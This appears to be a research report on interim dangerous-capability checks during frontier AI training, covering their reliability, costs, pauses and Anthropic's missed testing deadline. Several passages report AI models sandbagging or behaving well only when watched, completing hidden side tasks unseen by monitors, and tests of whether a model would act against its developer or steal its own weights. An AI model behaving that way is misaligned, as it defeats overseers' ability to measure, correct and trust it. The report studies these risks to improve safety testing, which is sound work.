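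A model that can tell it is being tested may deliberately do badly on a capability test, which testers call sandbagging. In a test of behaviour, it could look safer than it is by behaving well only when watched. Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 5 mentioned being tested much more often than earlier models, and that its internal activity largely distinguished tests from real use, though this awareness had only a modest effect on its behaviour. The news site Forkast reports that Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found such awareness in 41.1% of samples from OpenAI's Astra when the model reasoned at length.

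A model that knows it is being tested is not necessarily sandbagging. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 says the company's monitoring found no sandbagging. But monitoring is least likely to catch a model that hides it well, and Mythos 5.1 was among the best models Anthropic had tested at completing side tasks undetected. An unexpectedly low score therefore deserves investigation, just as a high one does.

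Once models get nearly everything right on a test, it can no longer measure further progress or rule out a dangerous ability, so the developer has to rely on other evidence. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which examines Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, found that most of the company's tests of autonomous work had reached this point. Anthropic based its judgement of the model's abilities mainly on a survey of 16 of its own staff.

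### Errors that exaggerate, and errors that go either way

Contamination, where test questions and their answers are in the training data, is the main error that inflates scores. The model may recall an answer that it could not have worked out, and a developer might then tighten security or delay a run for no reason. Contamination can also hide a danger when testers compare two models. If only the older model had seen the questions, its inflated score makes the new one look weaker than it is. Testers can check the training data for copies of the questions or write new, unpublished ones.

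Scores also rise and fall from one checkpoint to the next without any lasting change in ability. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) found that on BLiMP, a test of grammar, the differences between training methods were typically a few points, less than the variation between checkpoints of a single run, but average scores across a range of other tasks gave much the same result whether the researchers used one checkpoint or many. To reduce this noise, the researchers averaged scores over the second half of training. A developer checking whether a model has crossed an alarm level could also average several neighbouring checkpoints, although this would understate an ability that is rising fast.

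The same model can get different scores on different versions of a test. Anthropic updated its version of a virology test during 2026 to support newer models' settings. Opus 5's score fell from 0.59 to 0.55, while Mythos 5's rose from 0.56 to 0.59, which reversed their order. Anthropic didn't regard the differences as meaningful, and both models scored far above the experts' average of 0.221. But if an alarm level had been set at 0.57, the version used would have determined which model triggered it. Mistakes can also distort scores. In September 2026, OpenAI corrected Astra's published results on a health benchmark because it had set up the test wrongly.

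Expert judgements also vary. Three chemistry experts used a scale from 0 to 4 to rate how much Mythos 5.1 could help with a weapon. Two found it comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, while the third gave it 0, meaning it helped no more than a textbook or a simple web search. With so few experts, one person's skill at questioning the model can change the overall result.

### Predicting the finished model

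If researchers could predict a finished model's ability from a checkpoint, they could correct for some of these errors. The closest experiment to an interim check is *MobileLLM-R2* (2026), which concerns models small enough to run on a phone or similar device. Its researchers took a checkpoint every 50,000 steps of pre-training, gave each one the same post-training, and measured how well it used tools. They used the checkpoints before step 500,000 to fit a formula that predicts this score from the checkpoint's results on ordinary benchmarks, with a separate weight for each benchmark. The formula's predictions tracked the measured scores of later checkpoints.

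Once a developer has the formula, it can make a prediction without any post-training, using only one round of benchmark tests and 16 attempts at each question. But the researchers fitted the formula to at most nine or ten checkpoints, all from one run and all post-trained with the same recipe. A frontier developer keeps changing its recipe, and each improvement could make the old formula predict too low a score.

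Repeated attempts also help predict the effects of RL. Pass@*k* is the chance that at least one of *k* attempts at a problem succeeds. *RL Excursions During Pre-Training* compared checkpoints before and after RL and found that those with a higher pass@*k* beforehand generally had a higher one afterwards. This makes sense, since RL can only reward successes that the model sometimes achieves. In an interim check, a model that writes a working exploit once in fifty attempts should therefore worry testers more than one that never does, even if both average close to zero.

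Predicting which particular problems a model will learn to solve is harder. *What Will Post-Training Fix?* (2026) measured how well the gains in one RL run predicted the gains in separate runs from the same base model, for two base models. The median correlation was 0.50 for one and 0.33 for the other, where 1 is perfect prediction and 0 is none. Squaring these gives the share of the variation that a simple linear prediction would explain, about 25% and 11%. The best-matched pairs of runs reached 0.74 and 0.68, or about 55% and 46%. Predicting from another run still worked better than the alternatives tested, which used only the base model's own behaviour or a larger model's results. But it requires an earlier post-trained version of the same base model, which a developer halfway through pre-training a new frontier model doesn't have.

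Short trial runs can also help predict how well a full fine-tuning run will turn out. In *TuneAhead*, Luo, Long and colleagues (2026) made such predictions by combining a description of the training data with measurements from a brief, standardised probe run. Across more than 1,300 runs on a model with 7 billion weights, their method consistently beat extending the early part of the run's own curve. They designed it to keep developers from wasting compute on runs that will fail, so they trained it on ordinary tasks rather than dangerous ones.

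An approach that takes less compute is to train a small probe on one checkpoint to predict performance and reuse it on later ones. In *Fast and Accurate Probing of In-Training LLMs' Downstream Performances* (2026), reused probes predicted performance almost as well on later checkpoints. On one benchmark, a probe trained on checkpoint 200 scored 0.66 on that checkpoint and 0.67 on checkpoint 1,200.

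In an interim check, such predictions are probably best used to bring a test forward. Following up a forecast that a model will soon reach an alarm level takes little effort, even if the forecast proves wrong. A developer could safely skip a test based on a forecast that the model will stay below that level only if the error were much smaller than these experiments have shown.

### Why compute is a weaker trigger than it was

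Effective compute expresses a model's progress as a single number, which works tolerably well if the model's abilities improve together. They tend to do so during pre-training on a broad collection of text, but RL can be much more selective. A month of RL on exploiting software may make a model far better at cyberattacks but hardly better at biology, and a single number can't describe both changes.

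Raw compute is no better a guide. If a developer uses 10% as much compute for RL as for pre-training, the total rises to only 1.1 times what it was. That is far below a fourfold trigger, even if the model has learned to carry out whole attacks that it could not begin before. METR's template adds a six-month limit specifically to catch improvements from post-training, but six months is long enough for several rounds of RL.

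Compute used at answer time creates a different problem because it changes what a model can do without further training. A user can let the model reason for longer or make many attempts. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p* and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. For a model that succeeds on 5% of attempts, 16 attempts give a 56% chance of at least one success, and 100 attempts give more than 99%. These gains do not set off a trigger based on training compute.

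Generating many answers helps an attacker most when the attacker can recognise success. Someone trying to break into a computer knows at once which of 100 exploits worked, but a novice with 100 recipes for growing a virus does not know which one is right, and trying them all would take months of laboratory work. A checkpoint test therefore has to let the model use as much computing at answer time as a realistic attacker could afford, and a developer may need to repeat the test when that computing becomes cheaper.

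### When a safety buffer covers the gap

A safety buffer has to cover the model's growth between checks, its growth while testers work, and any ability the testers fail to bring out. Suppose a developer uses 100 hacking tasks, considers a model dangerous if it can solve 70, and sets the alarm at 40, which leaves a buffer of 30 tasks. It tests a checkpoint every four weeks, and a full assessment takes two weeks. The testers' methods miss about 8 tasks that a determined attacker could get the model to do.

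In the first case, the model learns to solve three more tasks a week. Suppose a check comes at the worst time, just before the model would set off the alarm, and the model scores 39. Four weeks later it scores 51, and the developer begins a full assessment. When the results arrive after another two weeks, the model in training would score 57. With the 8 tasks that the testers miss, the true figure is 65. The developer can still stop the run or strengthen its security before the model reaches 70.

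The second case starts the same way, but just after the score of 39 the developer adds a batch of RL environments in which the model practises writing exploits. The model now gains eight tasks a week. Its true ability at the time of the check was 47, so it reaches 70 in just under three weeks, about a week before the next check. At that check it scores 71 and sets off the alarm, but it has already been dangerous for about a week. The buffer failed because the developer had based it on a rate of progress that no longer held. The test that produced the score of 39 was as accurate as in the first case.

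A wider buffer would have helped, but it would also have caused more false alarms. Weekly testing would have helped too, as would a rule requiring a new check for any major change to the training. OpenAI's 2023 framework had a similar rule for algorithmic breakthroughs. Mowshowitz expects some future model to make a sudden advance in biology, and is not convinced that Anthropic's present methods would catch it beforehand.

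### Which version should testers use?

A strong argument for always testing the most capable version of a model is that a finished model's refusals can hide what an attacker could get from it. When Anthropic tested whether Claude Opus 5 could run a covert influence campaign, the fully trained model refused, so only tests of the helpful-only version could show that the ability was well below what an autonomous campaign would need. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 describes the company using the same approach two months later and finding a helpful-only variant more capable than Opus 5.

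The most capable version may also never be released, and a developer that tested only what it planned to release would miss it. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) describes an internal model that appeared more powerful than the company's best public one.

Trials with human experts take weeks to arrange, run and grade, and developers rarely want to leave a finished model unused in the meantime. They therefore start these trials on an earlier version and keep the quick automated tests for the end. Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4.6 at several points in its training, using both helpful-only snapshots and ones with ordinary safety training, and also tested the final release candidate. Its system cards for two later models describe in more detail which version it used for each test of biological and chemical risk.

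| Test | Claude Mythos 5 | Claude Mythos 5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Experts trying to get help with a weapon, and trials of how much the model helps people | Earlier helpful-only version | Generally the earlier helpful-only version |
| Automated tests on known biological weapons | Earlier helpful-only version | Earlier helpful-only version for several of the scores |
| Automated tests on novel biological weapons | Final version | Final version |
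| Planning exercise in which biologists defend a crop against an engineered disease | Final version | Generally the earlier helpful-only version |

The card for Mythos 5.1 contradicts itself on this point. According to a summary near the beginning, all the tests in the chapter used the final snapshot, but the detailed description gives the split shown here. The discrepancy makes it harder to tell whether the expert trials measured the model that Anthropic released.

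Anthropic described the earlier version of Mythos 5.1 as representative of the final one. For Mythos 5, it acknowledged in a footnote that it had not directly compared the two versions, although it expected their dangerous abilities to be broadly similar. That assumption is reasonable if little training separated them, but this is where a measurement would be most useful. An earlier version can lack abilities that the model gains in its last weeks of RL. Removing safety training may also weaken the model. Anthropic thought that the poor scientific judgement its experts saw in Mythos 5.1, such as wrong estimates of scale and overconfident plans, might be worse in the helpful-only version. Both effects would make the expert trials understate what the final model can do.

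Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, favour giving outside testers more time, because those who get only a week or so can do little more than basic prompting and ready-made tests. But they also point out that a model may change a great deal in 20 working days, so the version tested may be too different from the one the developer deploys.

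Developers could check whether expert trials of an earlier version still apply to the final model by running the same automated tests on both. If the final model scores about the same, the trial results probably carry over. If it scores much higher, the developer can repeat the most important trials on a helpful-only copy of the final model. Comparing the automated test scores would take days rather than weeks, but it could miss an improvement in the kind of open-ended work that only the expert trials measure.

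## What do the checks cost in compute, staff and time?

No developer is known to have published a full account of the compute, staff and time its interim checks take. In 2026 OpenAI gave a percentage for its monitoring, and Anthropic gave a rough count of the expert hours behind its alignment tests of one model, but neither figure gives the total for a check. Any estimate has to combine compute calculations for training and testing, the published costs of large benchmarks, and scattered figures for staff and time.

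For each check, a developer pays to run the tests, and may also pay to hold up training until the results arrive and to act on those results. In a large training run, automated tests use a tiny share of the compute, but stopping the cluster for a single day can cost more than all the tests together. Acting on a bad result can take months of security work.

### The computing that the tests need

A model with *N* weights does about two arithmetic operations per weight, a multiplication and an addition, for every token (fragment of text) that it reads or writes. In training, the program also has to work out how to change each weight, which takes about four more. Training on *D* tokens therefore takes about 6*ND* operations, and processing *T* tokens in tests takes about 2*NT*. The tests' share of the training compute is

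2*NT* / 6*ND* = *T* / 3*D*.

The size of the model cancels out, so the share depends only on the two token counts. Suppose, for illustration, that a developer trains a model on 20 trillion tokens and uses 10 billion in a round of tests. Dividing 10 billion by 60 trillion, which is three times the number of training tokens, gives about 0.017%. Processors usually work less efficiently when a model writes one token at a time than when it processes many at once in training. If they are a tenth as efficient, the share rises to 0.17%.

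Public benchmarks suggest that 10 billion tokens is a generous allowance for automated capability tests. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) tested nine models on nine benchmarks of coding, web navigation, science and customer service. The 21,730 attempts used about 2.5 billion tokens, or roughly 115,000 per attempt. Ten billion tokens would be enough for about 87,000 attempts of that length, and is 36 times the average used per model. One of Anthropic's biology tests, in which a model designs RNA sequences, allowed each model eight attempts of a million tokens each. Ten billion tokens would be enough to run that test 1,250 times.

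Tests of a model's behaviour can use much more compute. Anthropic generated tens or hundreds of thousands of transcripts for its alignment assessment of Claude Mythos Preview. If they were as long as the average attempt in Kapoor and colleagues' study, 100,000 of them would use 11.5 billion tokens.

The estimate depends most on the number of test tokens and the efficiency of the hardware. Testers who let a model try every task 100 times could turn 10 billion tokens into a trillion, which would take 1.7% of the training compute, or 17% at the lower efficiency. Long agent tasks also take more compute than 2*NT*, because the formula leaves out the work of relating each new token to all the earlier ones, which grows with the length of a session. But 6*ND* covers only pre-training, so the tests are a smaller share of total training compute for a developer that also does a lot of RL.

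Each check adds the same amount of compute, so one round a day in a 100-day run would take 1.7% of training compute. Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) gives an extreme case. Pythia, a family of 16 small research models, came with 154 saved checkpoints per model, and researchers found that evaluating them all could take more compute than pre-training had. For the illustrative model, testing 154 checkpoints on 10 billion tokens each would take about 2.6% of training compute.

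Preparing a checkpoint for the tests can take more compute than the tests themselves. Training takes 6*N* operations per token and testing takes 2*N*, so brief supervised training on 10 billion tokens adds 0.05% to the run's compute, three times as much as testing on the same number of tokens. The most demanding preparation would imitate what a well-funded thief could do with a stolen model. A tester who spent the full 1% of the training budget that Anthropic's 2023 policy allowed for would use sixty times as much compute as generating the test answers.

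### What published evaluations have cost

The prices of real evaluations provide a check on these shares. Kapoor and colleagues spent about $40,000, or $16 per million tokens. At that rate, 10 billion tokens would cost $160,000. Newer models can cost more per token. According to Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests AI models, OpenAI charged $10 per million tokens read by Astra and $50 per million written at the model's release in September. Ten billion tokens would therefore cost between $100,000 and $500,000, depending on the mix, before any discount for text that the model had already processed. These are customers' prices, and a developer testing its own model pays only for the computing.

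The Hugging Face article lists the cost of running one model or agent through a range of public benchmarks.

| Benchmark | What one evaluation covers | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified Mini | 50 repairs to real software | $4 to $1,600 |
| GAIA | Research questions that need web searches and other tools | $7.80 to $2,829 |
| RE-Bench | Seven AI research tasks of up to eight hours each | $140 to $840 |
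| MLE-Bench | 75 machine-learning competitions of 24 hours each | About $5,500 |
| PaperBench | Replicating 20 research papers | About $9,500 |

These benchmarks resemble the automated part of a capability assessment, though none of them measures a weapons or hacking threshold. RE-Bench and PaperBench are close to what a developer would use to test for automated AI research. They cost more than question sets because the model has to train other models or run experiments, and the tester also pays for the processors used in that work. Grading a PaperBench replication adds $66 per paper with a small model, or about $830 with a stronger grader.

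Running a test once gives a noisy result. On one customer-service benchmark, an agent's success rate was 60% on a single attempt but only 25% when it had to get the same task right eight times in a row. Hugging Face estimates that running every test eight times would have raised the cost of Kapoor and colleagues' evaluation of nine models from $40,000 to about $320,000, or about $36,000 per model. It puts the cost of training a frontier language model at $50 million to $100 million, so the per-model cost of repeated testing would be 0.04% to 0.07% of that.

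Simple question sets can be run with far less computing. One method cut a test of general knowledge from 14,000 questions to 100 with an error of about 2%, and others reduced computing a hundredfold or more while ranking models in nearly the same order. These methods suit frequent checks early in a run, when a model is far from any alarm level. Near an alarm level, a 2% error matters much more, and a method that preserves the ranking of models doesn't necessarily show how close each one is to that level.

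This kind of saving has been harder to achieve with agent tests. The best method in the article keeps only tasks that earlier models solved 30% to 70% of the time, which cuts costs by a factor of 2 to 3.5. But it also discards the tasks that no earlier model could do, which is a serious drawback for an interim check because a first success on one of them may be the clearest sign of a new danger.

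A higher cost is also weak evidence of better elicitation. On a test of web navigation, one combination of model and software cost $1,577 and completed 40% of the tasks, while another cost $171 and completed 42%. Kapoor and colleagues found that making models reason for longer lowered accuracy in most of the cases they compared. The researchers also discarded one agent's results on a benchmark because test data had leaked into its instructions, which they discovered only after paying for the runs. A developer that finds such a mistake at the end of an interim check has to pay for the test again, and the week's delay may do more harm than the extra expense.

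### The people

Human trials take far less computing but far more labour. Anthropic ran two on Mythos Preview. In the first, biologists with doctorates had up to 16 hours each, over three days, to write a complete laboratory protocol for recovering a virus from synthetic DNA. Twelve used the model, and six had only the internet. In the second, ten biologists used the model for up to 16 hours each to plan a catastrophic biological scenario. If all 28 used their full time, they worked 448 hours, which would cost about $90,000 at an assumed $200 an hour.

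This leaves out much of the labour. Graders marked the protocols against a 96-point scheme that listed 18 errors, any one of which would ruin the procedure, and several outside experts evaluated the plans from the second trial. More than a dozen specialists also questioned the model about biological weapons. The alignment assessment, a separate exercise, drew on "many hundreds of hours of expert time". Anthropic's card gives neither the total hours nor their cost. Even 2,000 hours in all would cost only $400,000 at the assumed rate, in the same range as the computing cost.

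The shortage of experts is a bigger constraint than their wages. Few people know enough virology to judge whether a model's advice would work, and fewer are free in the week when a checkpoint is ready. The Frontier Model Forum calls simulations of a whole attack "extremely resource intensive" and doubts that developers can run them on every model. It suggests running them periodically and applying the results to other models of similar ability. This saves experts' time, but the developer then has to show that the new checkpoint is similar, which is hard if its abilities have just jumped unexpectedly.

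Building a test also takes people, often long before the checkpoint exists. Testers usually compare a model with humans who have tried the same tasks. For RE-Bench, METR collected 71 attempts by experts at tasks of up to eight hours each, so this baseline may have taken up to 568 hours. In episode 47 of AXRP (2026), a podcast on AI safety research, METR's David Rein says longer tasks are harder to prepare because they require more specialised people, who charge more and fail more often.

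Checks have become more expensive to prepare as models have improved. METR's *Progress Report* (2026), which covers December 2025 to February 2026, describes an expanded set of tasks that the best models had already nearly exhausted. Most of the tasks in the original set had taken people eight hours or less, and METR now needed much longer ones. If a task takes a week instead of a day, each human attempt costs at least five times as much. The report says METR was "investing heavily in hiring" but gives no budget or headcount.

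A developer can spread the cost of a human baseline over several models. For the RNA test, Anthropic's partner Dyno Therapeutics, a gene-therapy company, already had results from 57 people it had tested since 2018. Once a baseline exists, testing another checkpoint only requires running the model and grading its attempts. Each interim check therefore costs less if the developer keeps using the same tests, at least until the tests become too easy for the models.

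Outside testing also takes up the developer's staff time. Charnock and colleagues point out that someone has to set up secure access, protect confidential information and oversee the testers throughout. The employees who know how to do this may have the least time to spare. The paper recommends a dedicated contact person and standard terms, so that the two sides don't have to negotiate every evaluation from the beginning.

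### From checkpoint to decision

Automated tests can be quick if a developer has prepared for them. Kapoor and colleagues ran their attempts in parallel on hundreds of virtual machines, which cut the time for an evaluation from weeks to hours. Before they built this system, setting up a single benchmark could take one person a week. But running attempts in parallel does not shorten each one. An attempt at an MLE-Bench competition still runs for 24 hours, and an attempt at replicating a paper in PaperBench takes 12.

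Most of the time in a full assessment is spent waiting for people. Suppose a team spends three days giving a copy of the checkpoint brief post-training and three more on automated tests. Experts then need two weeks for closer tests, and the company takes five days to review the findings and decide, for a total of 25 days. This timetable is illustrative, but it fits the Frontier Model Forum's estimates for the separate stages and comes close to the month that Anthropic allowed in its 2025 policy. A human trial can easily make the assessment longer because the developer has to recruit participants and have their work graded.

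Developers can do some of this work before an assessment begins. The Forum recommends arranging access and computing for testers in advance. Some developers write down their methods and scoring rules before they see any results, which also makes it harder to reinterpret an unwelcome score.

The fastest documented review took 24 hours, and Anthropic ran it on Mythos Preview before wide internal use. During that time, Anthropic restricted the first usable version to a small group and kept it out of tools, such as Claude Code, that let it act on the company's systems. Specialists in alignment, interpretability and security ran about a dozen light assessments in parallel. In one, they replayed a week of real requests from Anthropic's programmers to see how the new model would handle them. In another, security staff tried to get it to steal its own weights. Research leaders then reviewed a single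 recommendation before allowing wider use.

The company called this "a coarse go/no-go check", and it was narrower than a full capability assessment. It mainly tested whether the model would act against Anthropic from inside the company's systems. It included checks for sandbagging and for the ability to evade safeguards, but not the human trials of weapons-related skills. It delayed internal use but not training, so staff lost roughly a day of access, and reviewers had to do the additional work.

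Anthropic later concluded that its teams should have rehearsed the tests on an even earlier version to find faults in the setup. A rehearsal adds work but no delay, since the team can do it while training continues. Limiting access to a few people kept the model contained, but it was then used for fewer kinds of work than in ordinary use, where its worst behaviour later appeared. Better preparation would not fully remove this trade-off.

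Outside testers have usually had a few days to a week. Charnock and colleagues report that testers had about one week to examine Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 before release. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats at least 20 business days, or four weeks, as appropriate for most evaluations. These periods are all for testing before release. An outside test of a mid-training checkpoint would compete for the same people.

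### The price of a stopped cluster

A slow assessment leaves no processors idle if training continues on the main cluster while testers work on a copy of the model. If the developer stops the run to wait for results, the processors sit idle, and each idle day in a 100-day run is equal to 1% of the run.

Suppose the cluster has 100,000 processors and each costs $2 an hour. An idle hour then costs $200,000, an idle day costs $4.8 million, and the full run costs $480 million. These numbers are also illustrative. The Hugging Face article uses $2.50 an hour for a common type of processor, which would raise the cost of an idle day to $6 million. It also estimates that training a frontier model costs $50 million to $100 million. That implies a much smaller run, in which an idle day would cost $0.5 million to $1 million if the run also lasted 100 days.

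| Length of the stop | Equivalent share of a 100-day run | Cost at $4.8 million a day | What would fit into it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 1% | $4.8 million | A light review like the one for Mythos Preview |
| 3 days | 3% | $14.4 million | Automated tests |
| 14 days | 14% | $67.2 million | Closer tests by experts |
| 28 days | 28% | $134.4 million | Outside testing for 20 business days |

On the same assumptions, generating the answers for a round of tests costs $80,000, or $800,000 at the lower efficiency. Leaving the cluster idle costs $200,000 an hour, so the same money would cover 24 minutes of idle time, or four hours at the higher figure. One idle hour costs as much as 1,000 hours of expert time at $200 an hour. If a run has to stop for a check, it therefore makes sense for the developer to spend heavily on getting the answer sooner, for example by hiring extra testers or keeping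 machines in reserve.

Running the tests on a small set of separate machines would avoid most of the lost training time. The tests in the example need 40,000 processor-hours, so 1,000 processors, or 1% of the cluster, could finish them in 40 hours while the other 99% continued training. At the lower efficiency, 1,000 processors would take almost 17 days, and the developer would need 10,000 to finish in 40 hours. Even then, it would lose the use of a tenth of the cluster for less than two days.

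The daily price is closer to the maximum loss from a pause than to the typical loss. A developer that stops one run can often use the processors for something else, such as serving customers, running smaller experiments or running the tests. It loses the full amount only if it has no other use for them. A developer that owns its processors has already paid for them, so it loses the work they would have done, plus part of the electricity bill if they keep running.

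But a price per processor doesn't account for lost time, which may matter most to a company. A two-week stop can delay a release by two weeks even if the company uses every processor for other work. The company may lose customers to a rival or postpone research that depends on the new model. The loss could be close to nothing if another part of the project is already behind schedule, and far more than $67 million if a competitor is about to release a similar model.

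These other uses make it hard for outsiders to estimate what a real pause costs. A pause as long as OpenAI's two-week RL pause in 2026 would cost $67 million in the example, but OpenAI did not say how many processors its pause affected or how it used them in the meantime. The company wrote only that its new security standards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research".

### Acting on the result

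That phrase from OpenAI mainly describes what it took to act. The company had to isolate the places where its models run code, cut off riskier work from the internet and remove shared services that an attacker might exploit. Staff reviewed each paused workload to decide whether it could safely resume. On 18 August, a significant number of those involving Astra had yet to move to the more secure systems. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported that OpenAI had also shifted resources towards safety.

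The work followed both a security incident and early evidence about Astra's cyber abilities, so it can't all be attributed to a test result. It does show that such work can take much more resources than testing. Anthropic's security push in the same year, which no interim check had prompted, involved about 150 product engineers. If they had all worked on it full-time for two months, that would be 25 person-years, while the 448 hours in the biology trials are less than a quarter of one person's working year.

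Only part of such a bill can fairly be attributed to an interim check. If a model will need stronger security before release anyway, the early result only brings the expense forward by a few months. It may even reduce the total, since engineers can strengthen the systems during training instead of rushing at the end. The Frontier Model Forum also expects early assessment to help developers plan safeguards, and says it may reduce later testing.

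A false alarm makes the developer pay for a response it did not need. Suppose a round of tests costs $500,000 and has a 10% chance of wrongly triggering a two-week stop that costs $67.2 million. The expected cost of a false alarm is then $6.7 million, more than thirteen times the cost of the tests. If doubling the testing budget halved the chance of a false alarm, the extra $500,000 would reduce that expected cost by $3.4 million. A developer that spends less on testing may therefore pay more overall, even without counting the risk of missing a real threat.

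### Monitoring as a running cost

In August 2026 OpenAI estimated that its new monitoring system took roughly 20% of the inference compute that it monitored, meaning the computing a model uses to produce text and actions. *OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* (Constantin, 2026) omits from its headline what the 20% is a percentage of, so it is easy to misread as a fifth of all OpenAI's computing. Pre-training involves no such inference because the model is predicting existing text, so a training run would add no monitoring compute until the model began to generate its own text.

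Inference is a major part of RL because the model has to attempt each task before the training program can adjust its weights. For every token the model generates and learns from, generation takes about 2*N* operations and learning about 6*N*. If the hardware is equally efficient at both, generation takes a quarter of the compute time, and monitoring adds 5% to the total for RL. If generation is ten times less efficient, it takes about 77% of the time, and monitoring adds about 15%. These figures are illustrative, and OpenAI says its own overhead varies substantially between kinds of training and evaluation.

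An interim check ends when the testers have their answers, whereas monitoring continues for as long as the model works, and the computing it needs grows with the amount of text. If an RL run generates a trillion tokens, monitoring at 20% takes as much computing as generating another 200 billion, enough for twenty rounds of the 10-billion-token test. Checks and monitoring also overlap slightly, because OpenAI requires monitoring during evaluations in which its most capable models use tools. Monitoring the illustrative test would raise its computing from 0.017% of the training compute to 0.02%.

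OpenAI's staged design keeps the overhead down, but it works only if the cheap first detectors miss very little. In an experiment by METR, AI agents tried to carry out a hidden task alongside an ordinary one while another model, the monitor, tried to detect it. METR measured how detection depended on the relative strength of the agent and the monitor. If catching stronger agents requires stronger monitors, the cost of monitoring will rise with each new generation of models unless developers find cheaper ways to catch the same behaviour.

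## Which deadlines and standards have developers missed?

The best-documented breach of a testing deadline is Anthropic's. In October 2024 the company disclosed that it had finished a round of dangerous-capability tests three days after its own three-month limit. Most of the other known lapses involve incomplete tests or results published late, and some are only alleged.

### Anthropic's self-report of October 2024

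The company made the disclosure alongside version 2.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, after its first review of how well it had followed version 1.0. Anthropic's *Announcing our updated Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) mentions the delay and two other shortfalls. A fuller list on the company's updates page adds a fourth shortfall, about the safety buffer.

| What fell short | Anthropic's explanation | What it changed |
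|---|---|---|
| A round of tests ended three days late | The extra time produced better elicitation | Extended the limit from three months to six |
| Testers replaced the placeholder tasks that the policy named for autonomy, without revising the policy | The policy was ambiguous, and the new tasks were a better measure | Clarified the policy |
| Some tests lacked basic elicitation techniques | There was little risk of having badly underestimated the model | Began tracking such gaps systematically |
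| Testers had not designed the tests in one domain to establish the sixfold safety buffer | Existing techniques could not predict a buffer with confidence, so testers relied on observation and rough forecasts | Dropped the sixfold figure |

Anthropic judged that all four posed "minimal risk", partly because its models still tested far enough below the thresholds. It concluded that the policy needed more flexibility and that the company had to get better at tracking its own compliance. It also advertised for a Head of Responsible Scaling to coordinate the work.

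The third shortfall was probably the most serious, although the delay has attracted the most attention. The missing techniques were chain-of-thought prompting, in which the model writes out its reasoning before it answers, and best-of-*N*, in which it makes several attempts and testers keep the best one. Both are easy to use, and an attacker would use them. In the announcement, Anthropic wrote that it might have got "slightly better model performance" by adding them. It gave no measurement, although testers could have rerun the affected tests with both techniques and published the difference.

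This also weakens the company's reassurance about risk. Anthropic inferred that its models were far from the thresholds, but some of the tests it relied on had poor elicitation and some could not establish the buffer. The inference may well have been right, since models in 2024 were much weaker than today's. In May of that year, however, Anthropic's own teams informally estimated a roughly 30% chance that three more months of better elicitation would take Claude 3 Opus past its warning line for autonomy. Anthropic had deliberately set that line well short of real danger and was still redesigning it. Even so, the estimate suggests that elicitation could matter a good deal more than a three-day delay.

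The late tests were probably not interim checks in the strict sense, because in 2024 Anthropic applied the three-month rule to its most capable model and relied on the fourfold rule for models still in training. It has not disclosed a missed test under the fourfold rule.

### Two readings of the three-day delay

On the favourable reading, Anthropic almost kept to the rule and voluntarily reported the exception. The three-day delay was about 3% of the three-month interval. If a model were improving at a rate equivalent to a fourfold rise in effective compute every three months, three days would add about 5% to its effective compute. The testers also used the extra time to improve their work. Penalising such delays would encourage staff to finish on time with worse tests, or to stop recording the delays.

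The unfavourable reading is based on Anthropic's response. After overrunning the limit by three days, it extended the limit by three months, which loosened the only rule that reliably caught gains from fine-tuning. Three of the four shortfalls also led to a change in the policy's text, and only the missing elicitation techniques led mainly to a change in what testers did.

In a response to *Anthropic's updated Responsible Scaling Policy*, one reader objected that the new version had made its red lines more ambiguous and no longer named its evaluations in advance, leaving employees to design and run them. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* asked what a commitment means if the company can withdraw it without public scrutiny. A spokesperson answered that Anthropic has a defined process, in which the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose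 changes and the board approves them in consultation with the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Under this process, no single manager can quietly drop a rule, but everyone involved belongs to the company or to a body that it set up.

Anthropic's delay is hard to fault, but its decision to double the three-month interval is easier to criticise. If the problem was that good tests sometimes need a few more days, the company could have kept the three-month limit and allowed short extensions with a written reason. Doubling the interval makes more sense as a response to the other problem Anthropic described, that frequent rounds left its teams too little time to develop better methods. That argument is reasonable, but it would have been stronger if Anthropic had made it before missing a deadline.

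In *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), Mowshowitz discusses later changes to Anthropic's thresholds. He accepts that a developer must sometimes relax its rules, or it would never dare to write strict ones. But he thinks a change made in response to a pending event needs a much stronger justification, and that developers should honour a threshold even when they think a case "should not count". By that standard, Anthropic should have tried to meet the three-month limit for another round or two before changing the rule.

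### How staff can report a breach

The 2024 list came from the company's review of itself. Employees can also report lapses, and by May 2024 Anthropic had an anonymous channel for doing so. An outside firm hosted the platform at a publicly accessible link, so employees could use a private device or file a report after leaving the company. They could attach documents, and a random password let them return to add information and exchange messages anonymously. Reports went to the Responsible Scaling Officer by default, but an employee who did not trust that officer could send them to the board instead.

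The default route is awkward for complaints about testing because the Responsible Scaling Officer also decides whether the tests are good enough. An employee who thought the officer had approved a late or weak assessment would need to know about the second route and be willing to use it.

Critics welcomed the channel but asked Anthropic to publish the details, because a company could describe a good system in public and run a poor one. One suggested an easier alternative, having an outside auditor read the confidential policy and state publicly whether it was sound. Another wanted a route to a government body. An Anthropic employee replied that publishing the policy would do little to show whether the company followed it, and that whistleblower offices such as the US Securities and Exchange Commission's already operate regardless of what a company permits.

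Anthropic has since met the first request. On 24 March 2026 it posted an updated policy on reporting non-compliance and protecting staff from retaliation, which it had introduced internally in February. The update added reporting channels and a way for employees to ask informally whether something might be a violation. The informal option helps when the rules are vague, since an employee may not know whether a delayed test breaks one. Anthropic's *Voluntary commitments* also lists an emergency system for harmful uses of its services and a general forum for safety concerns, both separate from the anonymous channel.

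### Anthropic's later record

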